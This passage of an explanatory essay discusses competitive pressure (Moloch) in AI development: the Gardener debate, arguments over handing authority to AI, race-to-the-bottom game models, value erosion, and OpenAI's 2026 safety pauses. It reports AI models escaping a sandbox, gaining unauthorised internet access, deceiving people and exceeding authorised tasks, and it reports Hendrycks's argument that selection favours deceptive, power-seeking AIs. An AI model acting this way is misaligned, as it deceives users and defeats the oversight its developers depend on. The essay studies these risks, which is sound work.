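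Ricón adds that monarchs compete too. If a neighbouring country has very low taxes, a king must cut his own taxes or lose money to that country, just as an elected government must. Alexander's argument would therefore work only for a monarch of the whole world. Ricón doubts that the world needs one. Canada and Mexico couldn't stop an American invasion, yet the three countries stay at peace without a higher power to enforce it.

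The commenters' objection might not apply to a superintelligent machine, since robots could do the work of the generals. But the machine would first have to win its position, and Alexander argues that the winners of a fierce competition are those who sacrifice other values for an advantage. A developer who takes extra time to give a machine human values may finish behind one who doesn't. Alexander's solution depends on the careful developer finishing first, and his theory of competition gives no reason to expect that.

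Victory might not end the competition either. A Gardener in charge of many galaxies would presumably work through a huge number of copies or subordinate machines. If some of them were better at getting resources or copying themselves, they would become more common, whatever the original Gardener wanted. In *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith says that ending competition would take great foresight and control, including control over conflicts inside the system and gradual changes in its values.

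### Mistakes without rivals

Rivals also reveal each other's mistakes. When two countries try different policies, people can see which works better, then copy it or move to the country that has it. Under a single power, they have no other policy to compare and no other country to move to. Carlsmith lists stagnation, incompetence and sameness among the dangers of central control, as well as tyranny. He remarks that people love the idea of control when they imagine a perfect version of it, but that the version they get is different.

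Even a good Gardener has to stay good. Human tyrants die, and their successors can change course, but a Gardener would rule permanently. If it had a 1 per cent chance each century of going irreversibly wrong, the chance that it was still good would fall to one half after about 6,900 years, which is very short for a power that is supposed to look after the universe.

Whether the gamble is worth taking depends on how bad the alternative is. Let a good Gardener's future be worth 1, and let *v* be the value that would survive unrestrained competition. A bad Gardener's future is worth −*d*, so *d* = 0 means that it leaves nothing of value and *d* = 1 that it is as bad as the good one is good. If *p* is the chance of getting a good Gardener, installing one is better on average when *p* − (1 − *p*)*d* > *v*, or

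*p* > (*v* + *d*)/(1 + *d*)

| Value that survives competition | Chance of a good Gardener needed if *d* = 0 | Chance needed if *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% |

Alexander expects competition to leave almost nothing of value, so if a Gardener could do no worse than that, nearly any chance of a good one would be worth taking. But the right-hand column shows how much this depends on ruling out a cruel Gardener. The bottom row matches the commenter's guess that about four fifths of the value would survive competition in space. Someone who believes that should want a Gardener only if success is very likely. The formula also assumes that people must choose between one ruler and no restraint at all.

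### Many enforcers instead of one

Ricón rejects that choice. He distinguishes government, a single authority with power over almost everything, from governance, which can be small and specific. Two people can sign a contract and ask someone they both trust to punish whoever breaks it. People who use a lake can own it together and make rules for it. Even pirates and prison gangs have developed rules without a state. Ricón first thought of calling his reply "We are become Elua, destroyers of Moloch", because he thinks people themselves are the god Alexander is waiting for.

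One of his readers objected that such arrangements often rely on force. The fishers of Port Lameron Harbor treat a stretch of sea as their own, eleven miles along the coast and more than thirteen miles out, and defend it against outsiders. The objection is fair, but it does little to support the case for the Gardener, because protecting a harbour takes far less power than running the world.

Shared enforcement requires that no single member become too strong. Nine institutions can restrain a tenth of equal power, but not one that is stronger than all of them together. Alexander expects a superintelligence to be that strong. Ricón questions whether machines will improve themselves fast enough for that, and if they don't, there may be time for several systems and the institutions around them to keep one another in check. Alexander thinks having several such systems would be a disaster, because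 he expects them to compete rather than make agreements.

The Gardener doesn't have to be one mind. Carlsmith connects it with Bostrom's term "singleton", a world order coordinated enough to avoid such traps. A federation with courts and elections could meet that definition, and unlike a single ruling AI, it would have ways to remove bad leaders.

### Deep atheism and the wish for control

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the attitude behind the Gardener in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work people can. Carlsmith calls the attitude "deep atheism". Like ordinary atheists, deep atheists don't believe in a good God, but they also refuse to trust nature or intelligence by itself, since neither has to favour what people value. His main example is Yudkowsky. Carlsmith thinks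 the fear of Moloch goes deeper still, because it extends the mistrust to free markets and other unplanned order.

Some of the evidence for this mistrust is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky cites a beetle experiment by the biologist Michael Wade that supposedly ended in cannibalism, like the insect experiment in *Studies On Slack*. Carlsmith checked the paper Yudkowsky cites and didn't find that result.

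He also separates two ideas that deep atheists tend to conflate. The first is that people shouldn't believe comforting things without evidence, which he accepts. The second is that particular things, such as parents, institutions or markets, don't deserve trust, which is a factual claim that evidence could contradict. Constant vigilance takes a lot of effort, so the mere possibility of danger doesn't justify it. The case for a Gardener therefore has to rest on how markets and institutions behave, and their record is mixed.

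Someone who trusts nothing outside their control will tend to want more control. Carlsmith thinks Alexander ends up willing to risk Stalin, "at least substantially". He also thinks the Gardener awkwardly resembles the machines that deep atheists fear. People call an AI monstrous because it wants to rule the universe, but Alexander admits he wants human values to rule it, which leaves only the complaint that the AI wants the wrong things.

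Carlsmith shares many of Yudkowsky's worries, and he grants that accepting power, if one could do so without moral compromise, is very different from trying to seize it. But he thinks the picture of rival agents fighting over resources obscures some hard-won lessons. After Stalin, people have good reason to be suspicious of anyone who seeks total power, even for a good cause. Individual rights, pluralism, and checks and balances are useful because they don't require people to first identify who has the right values.

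#### Competitors who can't make a deal

Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025) gives the best argument for some form of Gardener. He says that *Meditations on Moloch* doesn't adequately distinguish two problems. One is the arms race, where both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so an agreement they can trust would help both. The other is a competition in which one competitor's values give it an advantage, and it has no wish to stop.

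His example is a "locust", a being that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A machine that wants paper clips needs resources to make them, so it might agree to a slower, less wasteful expansion. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, and would not regret it. Good people could also be at a disadvantage because they refuse to lie, because they stop to think about whether they are doing wrong, or because they have fragile human bodies to protect.

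How much a 1 per cent speed advantage matters depends partly on geometry. If two civilizations expand in every direction from the same place, the faster one reaches every distant galaxy first. If each expands into its own half of the sky and can hold its territory, the faster one gets only about 3 per cent more space, because volume grows with the cube of distance and 1.01³ is about 1.03.

Since a locust won't agree to stop, Carlsmith considers forbidding people to create such beings and limiting reproduction, military power or the settlement of space. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He concludes that the best futures probably need a good deal of restraint on competition, despite the risks.

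This is far less than a Gardener who decides where everything goes. One audience member suggested banning locusts and leaving everyone else alone. Carlsmith agreed that a narrow ban would be easier, but said people would have to check the other disadvantages of good values too. Another audience member thought his conclusion sounded like what liberal democracies already do when they limit capitalism, and Carlsmith said he wasn't departing deeply from that. But even a narrow ban would have to reach everywhere, since a single colony of locusts could undo it. It also couldn't stop locusts from evolving on other planets, though Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that humanity won't meet any.

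### The Goddess's slower route

The Goddess of Everything Else achieves much of what Alexander wants from a Gardener without putting anyone in charge, because groups that restrain their members outgrow groups that don't. When one group fails, others carry on. If a Gardener ruling the whole universe failed, there would be no other to start again from.

The failures along the slower route, however, include extinct species and enslaved tribes, and once people have weapons that could kill everyone, a single failure might end the process. Alexander avoids this outcome by having some people survive his nuclear war. The route could also lead to a Gardener by accident, because a civilization that absorbed its last rival would be a supreme power. It would have become one by winning, whatever its values were.

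### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, companies that build the most advanced AI publicly disputed a similar question, whether people should hand authority to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on views inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to her sources, some employees believe that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They reason that once AI prevents disasters or cures diseases better than people can, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of turning "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. She noted that he has also said people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse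 decisions.

Amodei rejected the report's suggestion the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to think he wants people to surrender their free will. He compared the idea to old arguments for autocracy and said faster decisions wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. He also distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

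OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had both spoken against a handover. Mills reports Amodei's complaint that rival executives repeat slogans about human control without changing their products (*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). Constantin reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei (*Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, 2026).

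Amodei's distinction is clear for cars, because a machine can drive while legislators still write the traffic laws. It's less clear for dividing up a health budget, because whoever does that decides which patients get treatment. A society could hand a thousand such tasks to machines, each for a good reason, and still hold elections. But voters would be in control only if they could understand what the machines were doing and reverse it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that people will soon no longer understand finance, politics or science.

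Some people who expect AI to rule don't want it to. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that his industry shares this consensus because people think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He urged his listeners to reject it. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who thought nobody could stop superintelligence and saw rule by a machine as the only possible outcome. He hoped the machine would be benevolent, but this wasn't the outcome he preferred. Others do favour a handover. Williams's *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports one.

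In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argue instead for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also say that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, whereas Alexander's essay treats competition as the danger and concentrated power as the cure. Competition and concentrated power can both be dangerous at once, and a limit on AI would have to deal with both, since any company that ignored it could pull ahead of the rest.

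Mowshowitz argued in 2019 that Moloch hadn't won, but he is now much gloomier about this choice. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he says that every alternative to a handover he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. Someone would also have to enforce a ban on building it, but banning one technology takes much less power than ruling the universe.

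## How Moloch became shorthand for AI races and value erosion

In the first years after *Meditations on Moloch*, the name circulated mainly among Alexander's readers. LessWrong users applied it to various wasteful contests, such as scientists spending ever more time on grant applications while total grant money stays the same. By 2019, Mowshowitz could title a post *Moloch Hasn't Won* and expect readers to know who Moloch was. Most of these discussions were about civilization in general. In 2023, as companies hurried to compete with ChatGPT, the name reached a larger audience and became closely tied to AI.

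### From forums to the pause letter

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks to humanity's survival, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter described an "out-of-control race" but didn't mention Moloch. In April, the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, blamed Moloch for the speed of AI development in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. The notes to the episode, Fridman's *Max Tegmark* (2023), list Alexander's essay among the resources mentioned. In September, Tegmark made the same point more plainly, telling The Guardian (2023) that executives hadn't paused because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

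For a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories of the letter why they had signed it (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. Only Tegmark used the name Moloch, but others described the same trap. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers said that the companies don't want to destroy the world but don't trust one another to pause. Hardly any of the signatories had expected the letter to lead to a pause, though one thought it gave companies some cover for being cautious.

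Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, had a different explanation. He doubted that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver AGI would let researchers or ethicists get in their way. This kind of ambition isn't a multipolar trap, because someone who wants the glory of being first may not prefer a world in which everybody slows down, and so may gain nothing from an agreement to do so.

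By 2023, writers had begun to attribute Alexander's reading of Moloch to Ginsberg. Struckman and Kupiec, for example, credit Ginsberg with the idea that Moloch works through competitive pressure. Ginsberg's Moloch is a monster of machinery, money and armies, and the emphasis on competitors who can't stop comes from Alexander.

Liv Boeree used the name more broadly. On Clearer Thinking in November 2023, she said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had joined Google DeepMind in the race to AGI, and that each new competitor pushes companies to put more into progress and less into safety. She also blamed Moloch for deforestation, clickbait and the beauty filters on social media. After she applied a filter to a photo of herself, she no longer liked the original, yet filtered pictures attract more followers. She agreed with the host that a serial killer who enjoys hurting people would fall outside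 the idea.

Boeree also gave a TED talk on competition in AI, summarized in the Effective Altruism Forum post *TED talk on Moloch and AI*. One reader took from it that companies need conditions in which they can compete on better things, turning the contest into a race to the top. *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, a long video conversation between Schmachtenberger and Boeree, has a chapter on Moloch as a force behind AI development.

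Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, discusses many of the same ideas in his textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), which has a chapter on collective action problems that covers game theory and evolutionary pressures. The name Moloch also appears in technical research, including the paper on competing AI systems that puzzled Liberman.

### The Goddess on stage and screen

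The Goddess story spread mainly as a performance. People in the LessWrong community started the Secular Solstice as a nonreligious winter holiday with songs and speeches. A website for its organizers includes Alexander's *The Goddess of Everything Else (Abridged)*, a version for two readers. One plays the Goddess of Everything Else, with a note to make the lines "sing-songy". The other plays both the Goddess of Cancer and the creatures, so the same person gives the order to kill and expresses regret that nobody can disobey it. At the end, the second reader tells the audience that people have left Earth and live in contentment.

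On 13 July 2023, the YouTube channel Rational Animations released *The Goddess of Everything Else*, an animated film of the story. Boeree voices both goddesses, and the film's description refers viewers to *Meditations on Moloch* and *Studies On Slack*. One viewer admired the film but thought the ending might be naive, because people's sense of beauty depends on the instincts that the Goddess removes.

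In these examples, people use Moloch to explain why somebody won't stop and the Goddess story to give an audience hope that things can turn out well. Wilberg is unusual in treating both as models. Few people cite the Goddess in arguments about AI policy, perhaps because her method takes many generations.

### Two claims under one name

"Moloch is driving AI development" can mean that developers cut back on safety because careful ones would fall behind. It can also mean that competition among firms, states and AI systems will gradually erode human values, even if every machine works as its makers intended. An agreement among a few companies might prevent a disaster caused by haste, but it would do little for people whose employers and governments no longer need them.

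Averting the first danger could even hasten the second. A company will hesitate to replace its accountants with an AI that deceives it, but it has a strong commercial reason to replace them with one that is cheap, honest and obedient.

### A model of teams that skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled the race for AI nine months before Alexander's essay appeared. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

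A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. When μ is small, the teams are nearly equal in capability, so a little less caution can decide the race.

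Suppose first that the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. They all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth *se* to it, because the winner's AI works with probability *s* and the team then gains *e*. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, or

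*s* = μ/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/2 in a race of two and 1/5 in a race of five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

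| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity lowers the risk except when there are two teams and neither knows its own capability or the other's, where the risk is already zero. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous here. But when capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own, adding teams can reduce the risk, because weak teams take the biggest risks and are less likely to win against more competitors.

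More surprisingly, knowing who is ahead can make the race worse in the model. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a strong team that can see a rival close behind. Boeree says that Moloch thrives on imperfect information, but she is talking about whether athletes can tell who is cheating. Her claim and the model can both be right, because knowing that a rival keeps its promises makes an agreement easier.

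In this model, safety disappears only as μ approaches 0. Otherwise the teams stop cutting it at some point, because a disaster also hurts the team that causes it. This is milder than Alexander's six steps, in which the process ends only when competitors have nothing left to trade. The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows the real values of μ and *e*. The model also doesn't include agreements between teams, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend as a way out.

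*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model in which firms race once the market exceeds a critical size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Mergers, resource limits and binding commitments by firms can help under some conditions.

### When is it best to stop?

A race model shows what happens if developers have a reason to race. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, questions whether they do. She starts with an ordinary arms race, in which building weapons costs 1 and, if only one player has weapons, that player takes everything the other owns, worth 10.

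| | B doesn't build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't build** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A builds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If B doesn't build, A gets 9 by building and 0 by not building. If B builds, A loses 1 by building and 10 by not building. Building is better for A whatever B does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose the players are deciding whether to build AI, and that if either of them builds it, there is a 50 per cent chance that the AI destroys everything both players own. If A builds alone, it ends up with 9 if the AI spares their property and −11 if it doesn't, for an average of −1. If both build, each ends up with −1 or −11, for an average of −6.

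| | B doesn't build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't build** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A should still build if B does, because −6 is better than −10. But if B stops, A should stop too, because 0 is better than −1. The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, so two players who trust each other to stop have no reason to cheat.

More generally, let *p* be the chance of destruction. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which is negative when *p* is above 45 per cent. Building against a rival who builds is worth −1 − 10*p*, which is worse than −10 when *p* is above 90 per cent. With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma below 45 per cent and a stag hunt between 45 and 90. Above 90, nobody should build, whatever the others do. Grace compares this last case to eating sand, which people everywhere avoid without a treaty because they know it is bad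 for them.

Players in the stag hunt can still fail to coordinate on stopping, but they need less trust in each other when both think AI is more dangerous. At *p* = 50 per cent, A should stop only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that B will stop. At *p* = 70 per cent, A needs to be only 29 per cent sure.

Grace invented the payoffs, and she points out that human extinction isn't just ten times as bad as the cost of some research. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong post from 2026, replaces them with general quantities. Suppose that winning is worth *W* and doom costs *D*. Building alone is then worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, so stopping is best if the rival stops whenever

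*p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*)

The threshold is 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if doom is 99 times as bad. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. By their estimates, an agreement with China might therefore be possible without penalties if each side could check what the other was doing.

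How bad it is to lose the race makes no difference in this formula, but it does affect how much trust the players need. Suppose *W* = 1, *D* = 9 and *p* is 20 per cent. If the harm from losing the race is 1, a player should stop when it is more than 44 per cent sure that its rival will stop. If the harm is 5, it needs to be 71 per cent sure. People who fear a rival's victory are therefore harder to reassure, even when the game is a stag hunt.

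A commenter on the post added that building superintelligence quickly might let an ageing politician or executive live more or less forever, which would make *W* very large for that person. The players may also disagree about *p*, and one confident developer can then turn a stag hunt into a race. With Grace's payoffs, a developer who thinks the risk is 30 per cent will build even if everyone else stops. A rival who thinks it is 60 per cent would have stopped if the others did, but now expects −7 from building and −10 from staying out, so it builds too.

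Going faster isn't always the best strategy, even in a race. Grace made a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between capabilities and safety, and half of one side's safety work also helps the other. In one example, unsafe AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and the opponent puts all its effort into capabilities and has somewhat worse plans for the future. The first side's best strategy is still to put all its effort into safety. It gives up any chance of finishing first, but it makes the opponent's AI much safer, and Grace calculates that the added safety is worth more. The result depends on the opponent using the safety research.

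#### Racing without a race

In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace also distinguishes behaviour from incentives. She imagines chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, so playing chess won't win them anything. Similarly, companies may be racing towards AI even though going fast isn't in their interest. She compares them to cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

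Grace's argument challenges the common use of Moloch. The name suggests that developers have no choice, but if Grace is right, some of them have made a mistake and might stop if they had better information. The distinction is harder to apply to an individual company, because shareholders and staff may reward speed long before anyone finds out whether the AI is dangerous.

Recent studies still disagree about the incentives countries face in developing AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for the research organization RAND, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other. *The Selfish Moratorium* summarizes a paper by Roussel and colleagues (2026), which finds that a ban on superintelligence is in a country's own interest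 under certain conditions. The summary leaves open whether those conditions currently hold.

Some historical cases support Grace's argument. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down over safety or ethical worries, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Countries with very different cultures have often become cautious about the same things without a treaty. But a country that delays a vaccine doesn't expect its rivals to use theirs to take over the world, so these cases are weaker evidence about AI than about whether people can resist economic pressure.

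### Losing values without an accident

In *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford, argued that if intense competition makes people trade safety for performance, it can also make them trade away anything else that slows them down. He called this value erosion. He suggested that global competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. In the long run, he feared the spread of countries, companies or autonomous AIs with bad values that nobody could change.

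Hendrycks gives an evolutionary version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that AI systems are subject to selection because developers try many designs and build on those that succeed. He expects companies and armies under pressure to choose systems that can act with little supervision, and he thinks this will favour AIs that deceive people, gain power and promote their own spread.

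He also considers the mechanisms that favoured cooperation in evolution, such as kinship and returned favours, and worries that they would exclude humans from cooperation among AIs. An AI might gain a lot by cooperating with other AIs that are fast, capable and similar to itself, and very little by cooperating with humans. The Goddess's method could then produce a rich and peaceful civilization of machines with no place for people.

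Selection among AIs differs from selection among rats because people decide which AIs to copy. Breeders turned wolves into dogs partly by keeping the tame ones, and customers who want honest AI could have a similar effect. But customers can select only for what they notice. If two systems look equally honest, customers will prefer the one that gets more work done, even if it cheats.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power even if AIs have no selfish aims. Like Alexander, it argues that businesses will care less about people once machines can do their work, but it extends the argument to states and cultures, which depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Changes in one area also weaken people's protection in others. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that make other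 workers easier to replace.

Suppose, for example, that a policy cuts wages by 10 per cent but brings in 5 units of extra tax from AI companies. If the government gets 80 of its 100 units of revenue from taxes on wages, it loses 8 units and gains 5, a net loss of 3. If wage taxes provide only 10 of the 100 units, it loses 1 and gains 5, a net gain of 4. In the second case, the government has a financial reason to make its citizens poorer. Voters could still remove it, so the argument holds only if elections also lose their power.

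Oil-rich countries are a partial comparison, since their governments can raise money without taxing citizens much. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions built in advance can protect people whose taxes the government no longer needs. Norway's government still depends on Norwegians to run the country, though, and a government with capable machines might not.

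*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adds the problem of speed, arguing that AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into a decade. It lists new competitive pressures among the challenges that would follow. Suppose companies that leave all important decisions to AI make up 1 per cent of the economy. If they grow 5 per cent a year relative to the rest, they will be the majority after about 94 years, and at 30 per cent a year, after less than 18. The slower growth would give several generations of legislators time to notice and respond, while the faster growth would leave that task to a single generation.

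The four works disagree about what causes the harm. Dafoe is mainly concerned with the choices people make under pressure, Hendrycks with the traits of the AIs that people copy, and Kulveit and colleagues with institutions that stop depending on people. A ban on deceptive AI would address part of Hendrycks's worry. It would not help with the tax example, though giving every citizen a share in the profits of AI companies might.

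All four are also mostly forecasts. To test them, researchers would have to follow institutions as they replace people with machines and see whether those that keep people in charge become less competitive. A fall in wages alone wouldn't confirm them, because law and voting might still protect the things people value.

### Restraint in 2026

The claim about safety is easier to compare with events, because companies have recently had to choose between speed and caution. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites concerns about a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under OpenAI's own safety rules. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the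 company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where developers run risky models.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During that pause, Reuters reported that the company had also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that stricter requirements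 were slowing releases.

These decisions are evidence against the simplest version of the Moloch story, in which any company that refuses a sacrifice goes under. OpenAI survived despite strong rivals in Anthropic and Google, but it didn't have to hold back for long. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026) notes the release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that month. A delay of a few weeks doesn't show whether a company could fall a year behind for the sake of safety and still keep its customers and investors.

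The sacrifice was also partly in the company's own interest. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, so customers may reward a company for withholding it. This is Alexander's third restraint, competition that rewards satisfying people. Competition is less likely to reward precautions against a rare catastrophe, because customers can't easily see whether a company has taken them.

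The motives for slowing down were probably mixed too. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported in September that at a staff meeting, Sam Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies. At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company short of chips loses less by pausing than one with chips to spare, so outsiders can't tell how cautious OpenAI would have been without the shortage.

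If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt, a joint pause would need penalties as well as trust. OpenAI has taken some steps towards common rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, before continuing it. The company admits it can't yet make such documents as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. It has also said it will press for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

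#### What should an agreement limit?

Altman and Brockman's 30 November proposal for limits on superintelligence needs a way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026). A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so an agreement could set a floor that no company's model may go below without adequate safeguards.

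Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work together, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text.

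His objection illustrates a general problem with agreements to limit competition. Companies that agree to limit one thing can go on competing in another, as countries that limit their battleships may build more submarines. The agreement might still gain time, but the companies could become more dangerous in ways it doesn't cover.

Publishing the figures gives companies some of the information about one another's models that they need to check an agreement. But in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, teams that know who is ahead usually take more risks than teams that know nothing. The figures are therefore most useful if an agreement follows soon. So far the two companies have only exchanged proposals, and neither has had to give up an advantage to keep a promise to the other.

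The proposed limits could also slow value erosion if they delayed the machines that would replace people. But the alignment tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed wouldn't slow it, because a model that passed them all could still take over the work of employees, officials and soldiers.

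## Experiments and models of AI systems under competition

Researchers can make AI systems compete for customers, votes or computing time and measure what gets worse, which is more practical than rerunning the race between AI companies under different rules. The best-known such experiment is *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) by Batu El and James Zou, who use the phrase for competitive success that makes a model less honest or less safe.

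### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They used 1,024 training items for each task and instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. Another model, gpt-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with short biographies, who read competing versions of each text and chose one.

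El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the models learned from the versions that the audience chose. In text feedback, the models also learned to predict what audience members thought of each version. A separate model, gpt-4o, then checked the new texts for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of texts in which it found each kind.

| | Qwen before | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama before | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
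|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| **Elections:** disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.22 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| **Elections:** populist language | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.4 | 25.0 |
| **Social media:** disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| **Social media:** unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

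Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm. The most striking increase was in Qwen's social media disinformation, which rose by 188.6 per cent, from about 17 posts in a thousand to 48. "Disinformation" here means any number that the source doesn't contain. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post gave 80. The exception was Llama's disinformation, which fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent even though its posts also became more popular.

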